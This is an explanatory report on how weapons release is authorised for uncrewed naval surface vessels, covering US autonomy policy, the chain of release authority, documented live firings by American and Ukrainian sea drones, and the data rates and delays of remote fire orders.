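# Authorising weapons on uncrewed ships over long-range links

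## What does it mean to authorise fire from a ship with nobody aboard?

An uncrewed surface vessel (USV) is a ship that sails with nobody aboard, steered remotely or by its own software. Navies have long used small ones as gunnery targets and to clear mines. Newer designs are big enough to cross an ocean and carry missiles. Trevithick (2026), in *Navy Orders 30 Drone Ships To Finally Advance Its 'Medium' Uncrewed Vessel*, reported in September 2026 that the United States Navy had ordered 30 medium-sized ones after years of struggling with such vessels. A month later Seck (2026), in *US Navy wants more visible role for drone boats as one deploys*, reported a first deployment.

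On a crewed warship, the people who decide whether to fire are near the launcher. On an uncrewed ship, their decision has to reach the weapon over a link, the radio or satellite connection that carries sensor data from the vessel and orders to it. The vessel is often beyond line of sight, meaning too far away for direct radio contact, so signals must pass through a satellite, a relay or the upper atmosphere. How much an engagement relies on the link depends on which parts of it people control themselves rather than leave to the ship.

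### One engagement, step by step

Suppose a USV with a radar, a camera and anti-ship missiles is on patrol when an enemy frigate appears 15 nautical miles away. The USV detects the frigate when its radar picks up an echo or a receiver picks up the frigate's own radar. Software joins repeated echoes into a track, which gives the frigate's course and speed. The track matters because the frigate can move while a missile is in flight. A missile flying at 300 metres a second needs about a minute and a half to cover the distance, and in that time a ship doing 30 knots moves 1.4 kilometres.

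Identification is usually the hard part. An echo gives a rough size and a speed but no nationality. To tell a frigate from a freighter, a person or a machine has to compare the track with the type of radar the detected ship is using, a camera image, the identity signal that most merchant ships broadcast, and any intelligence about who is in the area.

Deciding to fire means judging that the contact is a proper target and that attacking it now is permitted and sensible. At release, the missile receives the target's position and leaves its tube. It then flies to the target's predicted position and homes in with its own seeker, and some types accept corrections on the way. Afterwards someone has to assess whether it hit and decide whether to fire again.

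| Step | The vessel's own software | Another ship or aircraft | A human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Yes, with sensors aboard | Yes | Yes, watching a sensor feed |
| Track | Yes | Yes, and can pass the track on | Rarely by hand |
| Identify | Can propose an identity | Yes | Confirms or rejects it |
| Decide | Only if a navy has delegated the choice | Yes, through the people aboard | Yes |
| Release | Carries out the launch | Can transmit the order | Gives the order |
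| Guide | Little, once the missile has gone | Can send corrections in flight | Seldom |
| Assess | Can report what its sensors show | Yes | Judges the result |

Software can carry out most steps of an attack without the weapon counting as autonomous under American policy, as long as an operator chooses the target. The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), allows software to acquire, track and identify potential targets, point them out to operators, rank the ones an operator has selected, time the shot and steer the weapon to the target.

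The policy therefore sets its limit at the "decide" step and leaves "release" more open than a newcomer might expect. An operator could select the frigate at noon and let the software fire when the range is best, at 12:10. This matters for a USV because the operator's work may be over, and the link no longer needed, before the missile launches.

### Who holds the authority

Weapons release authority is the power to order a weapon fired at a target. A named commander holds this power or delegates it. Rules of engagement are orders from higher command that set the circumstances and limits within which forces may start or continue fighting. A shot is lawful only if the rules allow it and someone with release authority orders it.

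In the American system, the Secretary of Defense approves the standing rules. Commanders below can generally tighten them for an operation, but must ask their superiors for more permissive ones. A task force commander may reserve some decisions, such as whether to fire first on a foreign warship, and delegate others to subordinates who run air defence or the fight against surface ships. Each ship's captain then has authority over that ship's weapons within the limits superiors have set.

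Because captains have to sleep, they pass part of their authority to fire down to the tactical action officer, the watch officer who runs the fight from the ship's combat centre. The captain's standing orders limit what this officer may do alone. Typically, the officer may shoot at an incoming missile at once but must call the captain before attacking a ship.

Much of this delegation happens in advance and by category. In air defence, for example, "weapons tight" allows fire only at targets identified as hostile, while "weapons free" allows fire at anything not identified as friendly. A watch officer under "weapons free" doesn't need to ask before shooting, because a senior officer has already given general permission and left individual decisions to the watch officer's judgement. Delegated engagement authority is likewise permission given in advance, but it allows a vessel's software to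 select and attack targets within set limits. No officer receives that permission who could notice when the situation no longer resembles the one the senior officer had in mind.

The last person in this chain does not have to be on the ship that fires. The Department of Defense requires everyone who authorises the use of such a weapon, directs its use or operates it to exercise care and to follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. With a USV, these can be three people in three places. The operator may not hold release authority, in which case an order has to travel over one link from commander to operator and another from operator to vessel.

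A USV that loses its radio has only what people put into its software beforehand, whereas a destroyer still has a captain who can carry on under the last instructions received.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

American policy sorts weapons by who selects the target.

- A **semi-autonomous weapon system** is one intended to engage only "individual targets or specific target groups that have been selected by an operator".
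- An **autonomous weapon system**, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator".
- An **operator-supervised autonomous weapon system** is an autonomous one whose operator can step in and stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage.

The directive classes a supervised weapon as autonomous, not as an intermediate category, because the human can veto an engagement but doesn't have to approve it. This changes the purpose of the link. A semi-autonomous weapon can't engage until it receives a target selection over the link. With a supervised weapon, the operator uses the link to stop an engagement, so if no command gets through, the engagement continues unless the designers have built in a halt.

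People inside the US military have misread its policy on whether a human must authorise fire. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, then working on defences against drones, said that existing policy required a human in the decision cycle to authorise an engagement. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, contradicts him. The policy requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Autonomous weapons outside a few exempt classes need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding.

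Scharre (2023) points out in *NOTEWORTHY* that one exemption in the 2023 revision lets the military, without that senior approval, put a supervised autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vessel to defend it. The weapon may select equipment as targets, such as missiles or aircraft, but not people. Scharre led the group that drafted the original 2012 directive. That version required special approval for this arrangement because the group wanted people beside the weapon who could shut it down. Without that condition, the person supervising a ship's defensive gun may be on another ship, and their ability to shut it down depends on the connection.

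The semi-autonomous category is also unclear in places, because of the phrase "specific target group". A particular flotilla of enemy vessels qualifies, but a general class or type of ship does not. The directive's glossary is explicit about this, although Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) treats it as something readers must infer from the examples. The article makes a stronger point with a case about time. A commander approves an attack on a formation of tanks spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. The definition doesn't settle whether drones that then hunt the tanks down one by one are still attacking the group the commander selected. Boats scatter as easily as tanks, and a USV with poor communications is more likely than most weapons to be acting on an old approval.

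Whether a weapon is autonomous or semi-autonomous depends on how people use it as well as on its hardware. Just Security describes the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril that can reportedly carry out a whole attack by itself, but whose operator makes the final decision on each engagement, according to the company's chief executive in 2023. That procedure makes the drone semi-autonomous in use. The Department of Defense is stricter when approving weapons. It puts a weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes through the review for autonomous weapons, regardless of how its owners plan to use it.

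These are American definitions, and the Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that international forums have not agreed on any. They may also change soon. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, requires an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. The deadline passed in early September, but the January 2023 version still appeared to be the latest public text in early December.

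### Steering and shooting

An uncrewed ship can navigate itself across the Pacific without being an autonomous weapon. The clearest example is the Large Unmanned Surface Vessel (LUSV), a missile-carrying ship that the US Navy was planning in 2022. *Navy Large Unmanned Surface and Undersea Vehicles* (O'Rourke, 2022), a report for Congress, reproduces the Navy's budget description. The vessel was to plan its own transits, navigate by itself and obey the international rules for avoiding collisions, but it was to be unable to activate or fire its payload "without the deliberate action of a remote, off-hull human operator". The Navy also ruled out any components that would let the vessel fire from on board.

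That is stricter than the directive, which would allow software to time the shot after an operator had picked the target. The Navy chose this restriction in its own design, and a later design could omit it.

The software also separates steering from control of weapons. NAVSEA's *PMS 406 Unmanned Maritime Systems* (2022), a set of slides from the command that buys the Navy's ships, shows one module for manoeuvre and another for managing sensors and "effectors" (weapons, jammers and the like). An operator could therefore leave the steering to the vessel for weeks and still have to order every launch.

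The terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" can be confusing because they are used for both weapons and vessels. For weapons, Just Security explains that a human "in the loop" roughly matches the semi-autonomous category, and a human "on the loop" the supervised one. In the LUSV budget text, the terms describe how closely someone watches the vessel. "In the loop" means continuous or near-continuous observation or control, while "on the loop" means the vessel operates autonomously and prompts the operator when something comes up. An LUSV with its operator "on the loop" would still have been unable to fire a missile by itself.

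The separation does not hold for one type of craft, the explosive boat that destroys its target by ramming it. The hull is the munition, so whoever steers it over the last few hundred metres is aiming a weapon.

### Where the deciding human sits

A crewed ship within radio range is the simplest arrangement. Range here is mostly a matter of the Earth's curvature. For antennas at heights *h₁* and *h₂* in metres, the radio horizon in kilometres is roughly 4.12 × (√*h₁* + √*h₂*). An antenna 25 metres up on a destroyer and one 9 metres up on a USV can reach each other across about 33 kilometres, or 18 nautical miles. Inside that distance the controlling ship may well see the target with its own sensors, and the watch officer who would order a shot from the ship's own launchers can order one from the USV's. The price is that both vessels depend on one hull. When the US Navy sent a USV to sea with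 a carrier strike group for the first time, in October 2026, the trade publication Shephard put the problem in a headline, Shephard's *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?*

Replacing the destroyer with an aircraft at 10,000 metres extends the range to about 420 kilometres, by the same formula. The aircraft may carry the person who decides whether to fire, or it may only relay signals between the USV and a ship far over the horizon. If it is a relay, both links have to work when the decision is made. Aircraft also have to return to refuel, so continuous control takes several of them in rotation.

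An operator in a control centre on shore can reach a vessel almost anywhere by satellite. But the operator sees only what the satellite link shows of the scene, and may be outside the formation whose commander holds release authority.

The Navy describes the LUSV as controllable from a ship or from ashore and does not mention aircraft. According to NAVSEA, common control software was to go into both the shore centres and the combat systems of crewed ships, replacing the separate controls that each system had before. Common software should make it easier to hand a vessel from one controller to another, though someone would still have to decide who holds release authority after the handover.

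### The remote magazine

The LUSV was meant to spread the fleet's missiles over more and cheaper hulls. It was to be 200 to 300 feet long, displace 1,000 to 2,000 tons, and carry 16 to 32 vertical launch tubes, mainly for anti-ship and land-attack missiles. It would sail with crewed warships or whole carrier groups. O'Rourke also quotes the Navy's statement that the vessel would not be capable of executing a complete detect-to-engage sequence. Someone else, most likely the crew of an accompanying ship, would therefore have to find and identify the target, and the LUSV would serve as that ship's missile magazine from some miles away.

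In that arrangement, the watch officer on the destroyer decides using the destroyer's own radar picture, so the evidence for the decision never has to cross the link to the USV. The officer sends a short message specifying the missile, the target position and the order to fire, and the USV sends back its status. The message must be authentic and must arrive before the target data go stale.

When an uncrewed ship searches alone, its sensors provide the only view of the target. The ship has to send images or radar data to a human operator, who decides whether to fire and sends the order back. If the data arrives late or unclear, the operator can still authorise fire, but with less idea of what the missile will hit.

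The concept had critics from the start. *Two Platforms for Two Missions*, published by DiDonato in January 2022, listed doubts in Congress about the readiness of the technology and how the Navy would use it, along with lawyers' worries about incidents at sea involving ships without crews. DiDonato proposed keeping the magazine but moving it under water, which would hide the missiles better but make the link worse, since seawater blocks most radio.

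Another objection concerns the definitions. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole kill chain as the weapon system, whereas current policy looks at the individual weapon. The difference could matter for the magazine ship, whose launcher might always follow a human order while software on other ships found, identified and recommended the targets. Inspecting only the launcher would not reveal the software's role.

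Losing the link also affects the two kinds of vessel differently. A magazine ship cut off from its controller has missiles but no target, and giving its software permission to fire would achieve little unless the ship also had sensors and a way to identify what they detect. A vessel built to search alone already has both, so its owners could perhaps let it carry on without the link just by changing a setting.

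## Who gave the order in the live firings so far, and over what link?

Navies and defence companies have disclosed only a handful of cases in which an uncrewed vessel fired a weapon. The location of the person who decided to fire is known in only one case, and no owner has named the link that carried the order. The table excludes boats that explode when they ram their target.

| Firing | Weapon and target | Where the operator sat | Link | Who decided |
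|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Ranger*, United States, probably late 2020 | One SM-6 missile; target not public | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| T38 Devil Ray, United States, 23 October 2023 | Loitering munitions; a target boat | Ashore, in a Navy operations centre | Not public; the boat seemed to carry a Starlink antenna | The operator |
| Sea Baby, Ukraine, May 2024 | One R-73 missile; a Mi-8 helicopter (missed) | Not public | Not public | Not public |
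| Magura V5, Ukraine, 31 December 2024 | R-73 missiles; Mi-8 helicopters | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| Magura V7, Ukraine, 2 May 2025 | AIM-9 missiles; one or two Su-30 fighters | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| Saildrone Surveyor, United States, summer 2026 | Two JAGM missiles; a stand-in for a fast boat | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| Sargan 3000, Ukraine, September 2026 | 12.7 mm machine gun; a Russian uncrewed boat | Not public | Not public | Not public |

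### Ranger

In September 2021 the US Department of Defense posted a short video of an SM-6, a long-range missile used against aircraft, missiles and ships, launching from the deck of the USV *Ranger*. The post, reproduced in The Maritime Executive's *Pentagon Tests Anti-Ship Missile Launcher on an Unmanned Vessel* (2021), gives no date, place or target for the shot. *Ranger* was a 59-metre offshore supply vessel that the Pentagon had converted to test ideas for the LUSV.

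According to Scott's *SCO fires SM-6 from LUSV prototype*, the test probably took place in late 2020 on the Point Mugu range off California. That date is plausible because the ship had arrived on the West Coast from the Gulf Coast that October, according to the US Navy's *Ghost Fleet Overlord Unmanned Surface Vessel Program Completes Second Autonomous Transit* (2021). Four launch cells in a container on the aft deck swung upright, and one fired a missile using targeting data from a third party.

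So the shot was a trial of the remote magazine, which The War Zone's *Video of Ghost Fleet Ship Firing an SM-6 Missile* predicted would take its cues from warships, aircraft or satellites. The launch showed that a container launcher on a converted supply ship can fire a large missile, but it is much weaker evidence about remote command. The Pentagon has not said who ordered the launch, from where, or whether the missile hit anything. The ship may not have been empty, either. Many of the Navy's USVs can carry sailors to monitor them and steer by hand, according to PopSci's *Watch an uncrewed Navy ‘ghost boat’ fire live missiles*, and *Ranger* had gone through the Panama Canal in manual mode. If technicians stayed aboard for the test, the launch command may have travelled only a few metres by cable.

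The Pacific Fleet tried the reverse arrangement in April 2021. The US Navy (2021) reported that crewed and uncrewed systems tracked the target together and the crewed destroyer *John Finn* launched the missile. If the link had broken, the destroyer's crew would have lost their target data but kept full control of the weapon.

### Digital Talon

On 23 October 2023, during Exercise Digital Talon, a T38 Devil Ray, a fast boat from the American company Martac, fired small munitions at a target boat in the waters around the Arabian Peninsula. Task Force 59, the US Navy's unit for uncrewed systems and AI in the Middle East, ran the exercise. Navy officials told Fabey (2023) that the munitions hit every time and that a human operator ashore, at the task force's Robotics Operations Center, made the engagement decisions.

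This firing has the clearest public statement of who decided, but the statement leaves open whether the operator held weapons release authority or carried out the order of a commander nearby. It is also unclear how much the operator relied on the boat's own sensors, because crewed ships helped identify and target the mock enemy.

The weapon was a Switchblade 300, a small drone that carries a camera and a warhead and can circle before it attacks. The Navy's video shows one leaving a box on the boat, then the view from its camera as it closes on a stationary floating target. Binnie's *US 5th Fleet arms USV with loitering munitions* reports that the camera feed was used to guide the drone to the target. This lets a human stay involved in the attack for longer than an anti-ship missile does. Someone watching the feed can shift the aim or break off in the last seconds, but only if video and commands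 keep getting through until the end.

The attack probably used at least two links. A munition small enough for one soldier to carry has a short-range radio, so its pictures would have gone to the boat or another nearby station, and from there to the shore. The Navy has not said whether the operator ashore steered the munition or only approved the attack while someone closer steered it. The second arrangement would need far less from the long-distance link.

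PopSci, citing its sister publication The War Zone, reports that the boat appeared to have an antenna for Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet network. That makes a satellite connection to the shore likely but not certain to have carried the firing orders, since the boat could use Starlink for another purpose and receive those orders over a different radio.

### The Saildrone launches and ARES

The latest American case took place at RIMPAC 2026, a multinational exercise off Hawaii, where a Surveyor USV launched two Joint Air-to-Ground Missiles (JAGMs), short-range weapons usually carried by helicopters. The company Saildrone designed the ocean-going Surveyor for surveillance and seabed mapping. Nearly all public information about the launch comes from Saildrone's press release of 20 August, which Seapower published as *Saildrone and Lockheed Martin Demonstrate Missile Launch from Saildrone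 USV* (2026).

The Surveyor worked with the *Theodore Roosevelt* carrier strike group and acted on target data for "a surrogate high-speed surface craft", a stand-in for an enemy speedboat. Naval Today's *Saildrone's USV fires JAGM missiles in live test off Hawaii* (2026) says the Surveyor received these data, which suggests that another ship or aircraft supplied them. Saildrone did not say whether the target was a real boat or whether either missile hit. The Surveyor also worked with a helicopter to detect and identify a mock enemy radar, using a passive sensor. Saildrone listed this as a separate achievement and did not connect it with the missile shots.

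According to Naval Today, the JAGM can find its target in two ways, and the choice affects what the link has to do. The missile can home in on laser light reflected from the target, which requires a person or machine to hold a laser on the target until impact. It can also use its own radar and finish the attack without help. If the missiles used the laser method, a helicopter crew near the target might have done the most important job, holding the laser on the target, while the USV did little more than launch the missiles. Saildrone did not say which method the missiles used.

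The company calls the control system the Navy's Adjunct Remote Engagement System (ARES) and describes it as "a remotely operated combat system", which is the best clue to who fired. A person was therefore operating it. That person could have been aboard the carrier, on a beach in Hawaii or in a boat a hundred metres away, and the demands on the link would have been very different in each case.

An older Navy system has the same initials. Engineers at NSWC Dahlgren Division, the Navy's surface weapons laboratory in Virginia, developed the *Automated* Remote Engagement System to detect and track targets for remotely operated weapons (NSWC Dahlgren Division, 2021). It is unclear whether the system at RIMPAC is a descendant or just shares the acronym. If they are related, a July 2019 demonstration at Camp Lejeune, North Carolina, gives some idea of how an engagement through ARES might work.

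The vessel there was a 40-foot boat with a launcher for Hellfire missiles and a .50-calibre machine gun. Overt Defense's *Expeditionary Warfare Unmanned Surface Vehicle Demonstrated for Marine Corps and Navy* (2019) identifies the gun's detection and sensor system as the older ARES. The boat searched for threats by itself. Its weapon systems then used video and infrared cameras to pick out targets, alert an operator and supply the aim, and the operator decided whether to engage. The equipment allowed control from shore or from a ship, according to NSWC Dahlgren Division's *Navy, Marine Corps Leaders Witness New Expeditionary Warfare USV in Action* (2019). Bob Gripshover, who managed the work, said his team was not trying to develop weapons "where the machine is in control". The laboratory's account mentions no live shots, so the demonstration isn't in the table.

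This division of labour would count as semi-autonomous under American policy, but the software selects what the operator sees. An operator who gets an alert and one cropped picture over a slow connection is much less likely to notice a mistake than one watching full video, even though both authorise the shot in the same way.

### How much a test on a quiet range can prove

All these American firings were scripted. The organisers could choose the hour, clear the water, reserve radio frequencies and tell everyone which object was the target. If the link had dropped at Digital Talon, they could presumably have waited for it to come back before firing. None of the public accounts mentions jamming, an interrupted connection or a cancelled shot, but it's hard to know whether nothing went wrong or such problems just weren't publicised.

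There have also been too few firings to show much about reliability, even in calm conditions. Suppose that both launch orders at RIMPAC got through at the first attempt. If each order fails with probability *p*, the chance of two successes is (1 − *p*)², which stays above 5 per cent, the usual threshold in statistics, until *p* reaches about 78 per cent. The two successes therefore cannot rule out a link that fails three times in four. A hundred successes without a failure would bring the limit down to about 3 per cent, but only for the conditions of the test, and enemy jamming would change *p*.

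Digital Talon shows that an operator ashore can decide whether an armed boat at sea fires, as long as the connection works. The Navy chose to keep a human in that role in the 2023 exercise, even though letting the software decide would have endangered nobody.

### Ukraine's sea drones

Ukraine has fired weapons from uncrewed boats in combat. The Maritime Executive's *Ukrainian Drone Shoots Down Helicopter With Surface-to-Air Missile* describes how Russia sends attack helicopters to hunt Ukrainian sea drones before they reach Crimea or Novorossiysk. Ukraine responded by arming some of the boats with air-to-air missiles.

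In the first known attempt, in May 2024, a Sea Baby-type boat fired an R-73, a Soviet-designed heat-seeking missile, at a Mi-8 helicopter. The missile missed, and the helicopter knocked out the boat. Overt Defense's *Ukrainian ‘Group 13’ Destroy Air Target With Magura V5 Drone* (2024) traces this episode to Russian footage. There may well have been other misses that neither side filmed or that Ukraine did not publicise, so the success rate cannot be estimated from the published kills.

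On 31 December 2024, Group 13, a unit of Ukraine's military intelligence service (HUR), fired R-73 missiles from a Magura V5 uncrewed boat at Russian Mi-8 helicopters near Cape Tarkhankut in Crimea. HUR first claimed that it had destroyed one helicopter and damaged another (Rozouvan, *Ukraine says Magura V5 USV downed Russian Mi-8 helicopter with adapted AAM*). Two days later it raised the claim to two destroyed and a third damaged. Russian military bloggers confirmed losses, and one wrote of "crews" in the plural (Litnarovych, 2025, *Ukrainian Maritime Drone Takes Down Two Russian Mi-8 Helicopters Near Crimea*).

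The Aviationist's *Ukrainian Surface Drone Equipped with R-73 Air-to-Air Missiles* (2024) reports that the Ukrainian defence ministry posted video of a helicopter, seen through the boat's targeting system, on the day of the fight. The boat either sent the pictures over a link, in which case an operator could have used them to choose the target and fire, or brought the recording home within hours. A link seems more likely, though the video alone doesn't prove it.

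The second success came on 2 May 2025. According to HUR's head, Kyrylo Budanov, two of three Magura V7 boats fired American heat-seeking AIM-9 Sidewinder missiles and shot down two Su-30 fighters. There is video of only the first aircraft. The War Zone's *Two Russian Su-30 Flankers Downed By AIM-9s Fired From Drone Boats* (2025) could not verify Budanov's account, and Kasapoglu's *Ukraine Military Situation Report* says only that "at least one" was shot down. Russian channels acknowledged the loss of one.

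Budanov gave no details of the operator or the link, presumably because they would help Russia decide what to jam. A Russian commentator placed the shootdown about 50 kilometres west of Novorossiysk, which is more than 400 kilometres from any coast that Ukraine held. By the horizon formula in the previous section, a 100-metre mast on shore can directly reach a boat antenna 2 metres above the water only out to about 47 kilometres. If a person in Ukraine gave the order to fire, it must have gone beyond line of sight, most likely by satellite. Many photographs of Ukrainian sea drones show Starlink terminals, so Starlink is the obvious candidate for these boats too.

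The geography is equally consistent with software aboard the boats choosing when to fire. Ukraine has not claimed this, and a person watching through the boat's camera is the simpler explanation. But HUR has kept secret how the shots were authorised, so they do not prove that remote authorisation works in war.

The type of missile also affects how much the firing depended on the link. The War Zone at first assumed that the boats carried the older AIM-9M, whose seeker has a narrow view. With a fixed launcher, the whole boat would have had to turn towards a fast jet to get a lock, which is difficult with even a short delay in the steering. A month later Budanov said the missiles were the newer AIM-9X (UNITED24 Media, *Ukrainian Magura V7 Drones Used AIM-9X Missiles to Destroy Russian Su-30 Jet*, 2025), which can lock on to targets well off to the side. Losing the link after launch does not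 affect the result with any of these heat-seeking missiles.

The targets now include boats as well as aircraft. In September 2026 the Ukrainian Navy said that a Sargan 3000, an uncrewed boat with a 12.7 mm gun on a remote weapon station, had destroyed a Russian uncrewed boat in the Black Sea. The Navy called it the first battle between marine drones (Nowakowsky, 2026, *'First-ever battle'*). Unless software tracks the target, a gun needs a better connection than a heat-seeking missile does, because the gunner has to keep correcting the aim as the target moves. It is not known how the Sargan's remote crew and its software divided this work.

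Turkish and Israeli companies have also fired missiles from uncrewed boats in trials. Turkey, Israel and China do not appear to have published which link carried the order for any particular shot.

### The vessel with the Theodore Roosevelt

On 14 October 2026 the acting Navy Secretary, Hung Cao, announced that the *Theodore Roosevelt* strike group had deployed with a medium-sized USV, too large to stow on another ship. "Imagine having more guns out there," he said. Navy spokespeople would not identify the vessel when Vincent asked (*US Navy deploys unmanned maritime drone to support carrier strike group*, 2026). In mid-November Shephard noted that the Navy had still not identified the vessel or disclosed its payload.

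The vessel is almost certainly *Seahawk*, a 145-ton trimaran. Its builder, Leidos, said on 8 September that *Seahawk* was operating with the strike group, according to Naval Today's *US Navy deploys USV with Carrier Strike Group for first time* (2026). The two had trained together in April. A photograph by Plummer (2026), in *Theodore Roosevelt Carrier Strike Group Trains with Unmanned Surface Vessel*, shows a sailor operating *Seahawk* through a "local teleoperated control system", and another by Plummer shows destroyer squadron staff aboard the carrier taking part in the exercise. "Local" suggests that the operator was close by, at least that day.

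*Seahawk* probably does not carry any of the guns Cao had in mind. Leidos delivered it unarmed in 2021, with surveillance equipment and a sonar for tracking submarines, and the Navy has not released its current configuration, according to The Maritime Executive's *Unmanned Vessel Deploys With Carrier Strike Group for the First Time* (2026). Breaking Defense gives its role as anti-submarine warfare and monitoring shipping. Cao may have been talking about the future. However, the same strike group worked with Saildrone on the JAGM launches a few months earlier, so some of its staff have recently seen an uncrewed boat launch missiles. Seck wrote at the end of October that key questions had remained about how the Navy plans to use such vessels.

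The deployment will test endurance and routine control more severely than any exercise so far. It may be less of a test of links over long distances, because a USV that stays near its escorts can take orders by direct radio. Admiral Daryl Caudle, the chief of naval operations, raised the problem of distance a week before Cao's announcement, when he contrasted the success of uncrewed systems on land in Ukraine with having to cross 5,000 nautical miles of the Pacific. Naval Today reports that *Seahawk* can maintain control through alternative communications paths if its primary link fails, but this refers to control of the vessel. If the Navy has put weapons aboard, it has not said whether an order to fire could also use those paths.

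## How much data and time does a remote decision to fire need?

An order to fire is a short message. Suppose it gives the missile to use, the target's position to the nearest metre, its course and speed, the time of the sighting and a code that proves who sent the order. The position needs 51 bits, the course and speed 22, the time 17, the choice of missile about 10 and a strong code 256 bits. That comes to roughly 360 bits, about the same as 45 characters of plain text, and almost any radio a ship carries could deliver it.

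The evidence behind a decision to fire can take ten thousand times more data than the order itself. It has to cross the link when the USV searches alone, but not when the USV serves as a destroyer's remote magazine.

### The order and the evidence

Orders and evidence also have different link requirements. The National Academies' *Tactical Information Networks*, an appendix to a study of naval networks from around 2000, rates weapon control as needing a low data rate, little delay and very high reliability. Imagery needs a high data rate but can arrive late and with some errors. Errors matter more in orders because one wrong bit in a target position could move the aim point by hundreds of kilometres, rather than just leaving a speck in a photograph. An authentication code should catch the error, but the sender then has to transmit the order again.

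Some military radios are built to carry much less data to a vehicle than from it. The tactical common data link, which brings pictures back from aircraft, carried 200 kilobits per second (kbps) up to the aircraft and 10 megabits per second (Mbps) down, fifty times as much.

A track report, which gives a contact's position, course, speed and supposed identity, takes more data than an order but less than a photograph. The main American radio network for such reports is Link 16. It divides time into slots of 7.8 milliseconds, each carrying 225 to 900 bits, and all the ships and aircraft in one network share 28.8 to 115.2 kbps. If each report fits into 225 bits and the vessel updates it every 12 seconds, reports on a hundred contacts take up less than 2 kbps.

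The table compares sending times on a slow link, at Link 16's lowest rate, and on a satellite link of the sort now sold for USVs. The photograph's assumed size is 500 kilobytes after compression.

| Message | Size | At 28.8 kbps | At 3.8 Mbps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order to fire | 360 bits | 13 milliseconds | 0.1 milliseconds |
| Track report | 225 bits | 8 milliseconds | under 0.1 milliseconds |
| Photograph | 4 megabits | 2 minutes 19 seconds | 1.1 seconds |
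| Ten seconds of video at 5 Mbps | 50 megabits | 29 minutes | 13 seconds |

Published video rates come mostly from drones. CorpWatch's *Drone, Inc* gives 1 to 3 Mbps for an older American drone camera and 3 to 10 Mbps for its successor. The satellite operator Intelsat (2023) reports a test that sent high-definition video at 3.9 Mbps from a very small aircraft antenna. For USVs, Inmarsat Government (2023) advertises up to 3.8 Mbps from the vessel in L-band, a low frequency range that suits small antennas, and up to 12 Mbps in the higher Ka-band. So a single USV can probably send live video good enough to show a ship's shape if its link runs close to the advertised maximum. Jamming can push the rate far below that, and so can overload, which the Navy ran into in April 2025.

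Many drones have a second, slower link as a backup. Tong, an industry speaker quoted by SpaceNews, said the drones' backup L-band link could not carry the sensor data that people on the ground needed. It could easily have carried an order to fire, though. A USV on a similar backup link could still receive and carry out that order when its operator could no longer see what it was aiming at, and a status light reading "connected" would not reveal this.

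### Thirty vessels at once

If all 30 of the medium-sized USVs on order received an order to fire in the same second, the messages would need about 11 kbps. A hundred track reports from each would need about 56 kbps. Live video from each at 5 Mbps would need 150 Mbps.

The Navy's entire long-distance satellite capacity during the 2003 invasion of Iraq was about 50 Mbps, according to figures in the National Research Council's *C4ISR for Future Naval Strike Groups* (2006). Satellites have improved enormously since then, and a fleet could buy 150 Mbps today, but better cameras also need more data. *SATCOM Supply Versus Demand and the Impact on Remotely Piloted Aircraft ISR* (Baghal, 2016) describes a 2010 Air Force plan to increase daily drone patrols by 44 per cent, from 45 to 65. Planners expected the required data rate to rise by 600 per cent, largely because each aircraft would carry better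 sensors. Multiplying today's video stream by the number of ships is therefore likely to give too low an estimate.

In AFCEA's *The U.S. Navy Breaks New Ground With Unmanned Autonomy*, retired Navy captain George Galdorisi proposes that software on the vessel send only the data the decision-maker vitally needs. He describes a 2025 demonstration by the US Joint Staff in which three uncrewed surface vessels used onboard computers to detect, classify and track mock enemy boats, so they did not have to send the raw sensor data to a human first.

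Having software on the ship classify the contact solves the data problem by moving part of the judgement from the person to the software. A message such as "patrol boat, hostile, 94 per cent" fits into a few hundred bits, but the person who receives it has no way to check it. A cropped photograph of the contact is a reasonable compromise. At 40 kilobytes, it would take 11 seconds to send on a 28.8 kbps link, and a person could at least notice fishing nets on the deck of a supposed patrol boat. The person would still be relying on the software to crop the right contact.

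### Where the delay comes from

The time a message needs to arrive is roughly

*T = d/c + L/R + w*

where *d* is the distance the signal travels, *c* the speed of light, *L* the length of the message in bits, *R* the data rate and *w* the time the message spends waiting in queues and being processed.

A geostationary satellite stays above one spot on the equator at a height of 35,786 km. A signal travels about 71,600 km up to it and back down, which takes at least 0.24 seconds. Sending an order and receiving the vessel's confirmation therefore takes at least 0.48 seconds. Receiving a picture and sending an order in response, which is the more important exchange, has the same minimum delay. For a vessel near the edge of the satellite's view, each trip up and down takes about 0.28 seconds.

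A satellite at 550 km, the height at which many Starlink satellites fly, adds only about 4 milliseconds to a one-way trip when it is overhead. Crossing the 5,000 nautical miles of Pacific that Admiral Caudle mentioned takes another 31 milliseconds by laser from satellite to satellite, or about 46 through optical fibre, where light is slower.

Measured delays are much longer than these minimums. Thirtyacre, in *Remotely Piloted Aircraft C2 Latency during Air-to-Air Combat*, gives a range of 0.25 to 1.0 seconds one way for drones flown beyond line of sight, and CorpWatch puts the delay from the United States to a drone over Yemen at about a second. Distance explains a quarter of that second. The rest presumably comes from compressing and encrypting video and passing it through ground networks, and a lower satellite would not shorten that part. American drones have started to use low-orbit satellites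 anyway. General Atomics' *Capability Provides Global Coverage That Enables Operations Anywhere in the World* (2023) announced a December 2022 test flight of a Reaper drone with a low-orbit command link.

The time it takes to send a photograph often depends more on the data rate than on the satellite's orbit. Switching from a geostationary satellite to one in low orbit saves around 0.2 seconds, while increasing the data rate from 28.8 kbps to 3.8 Mbps saves more than two minutes.

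### How delay affects a remote operator

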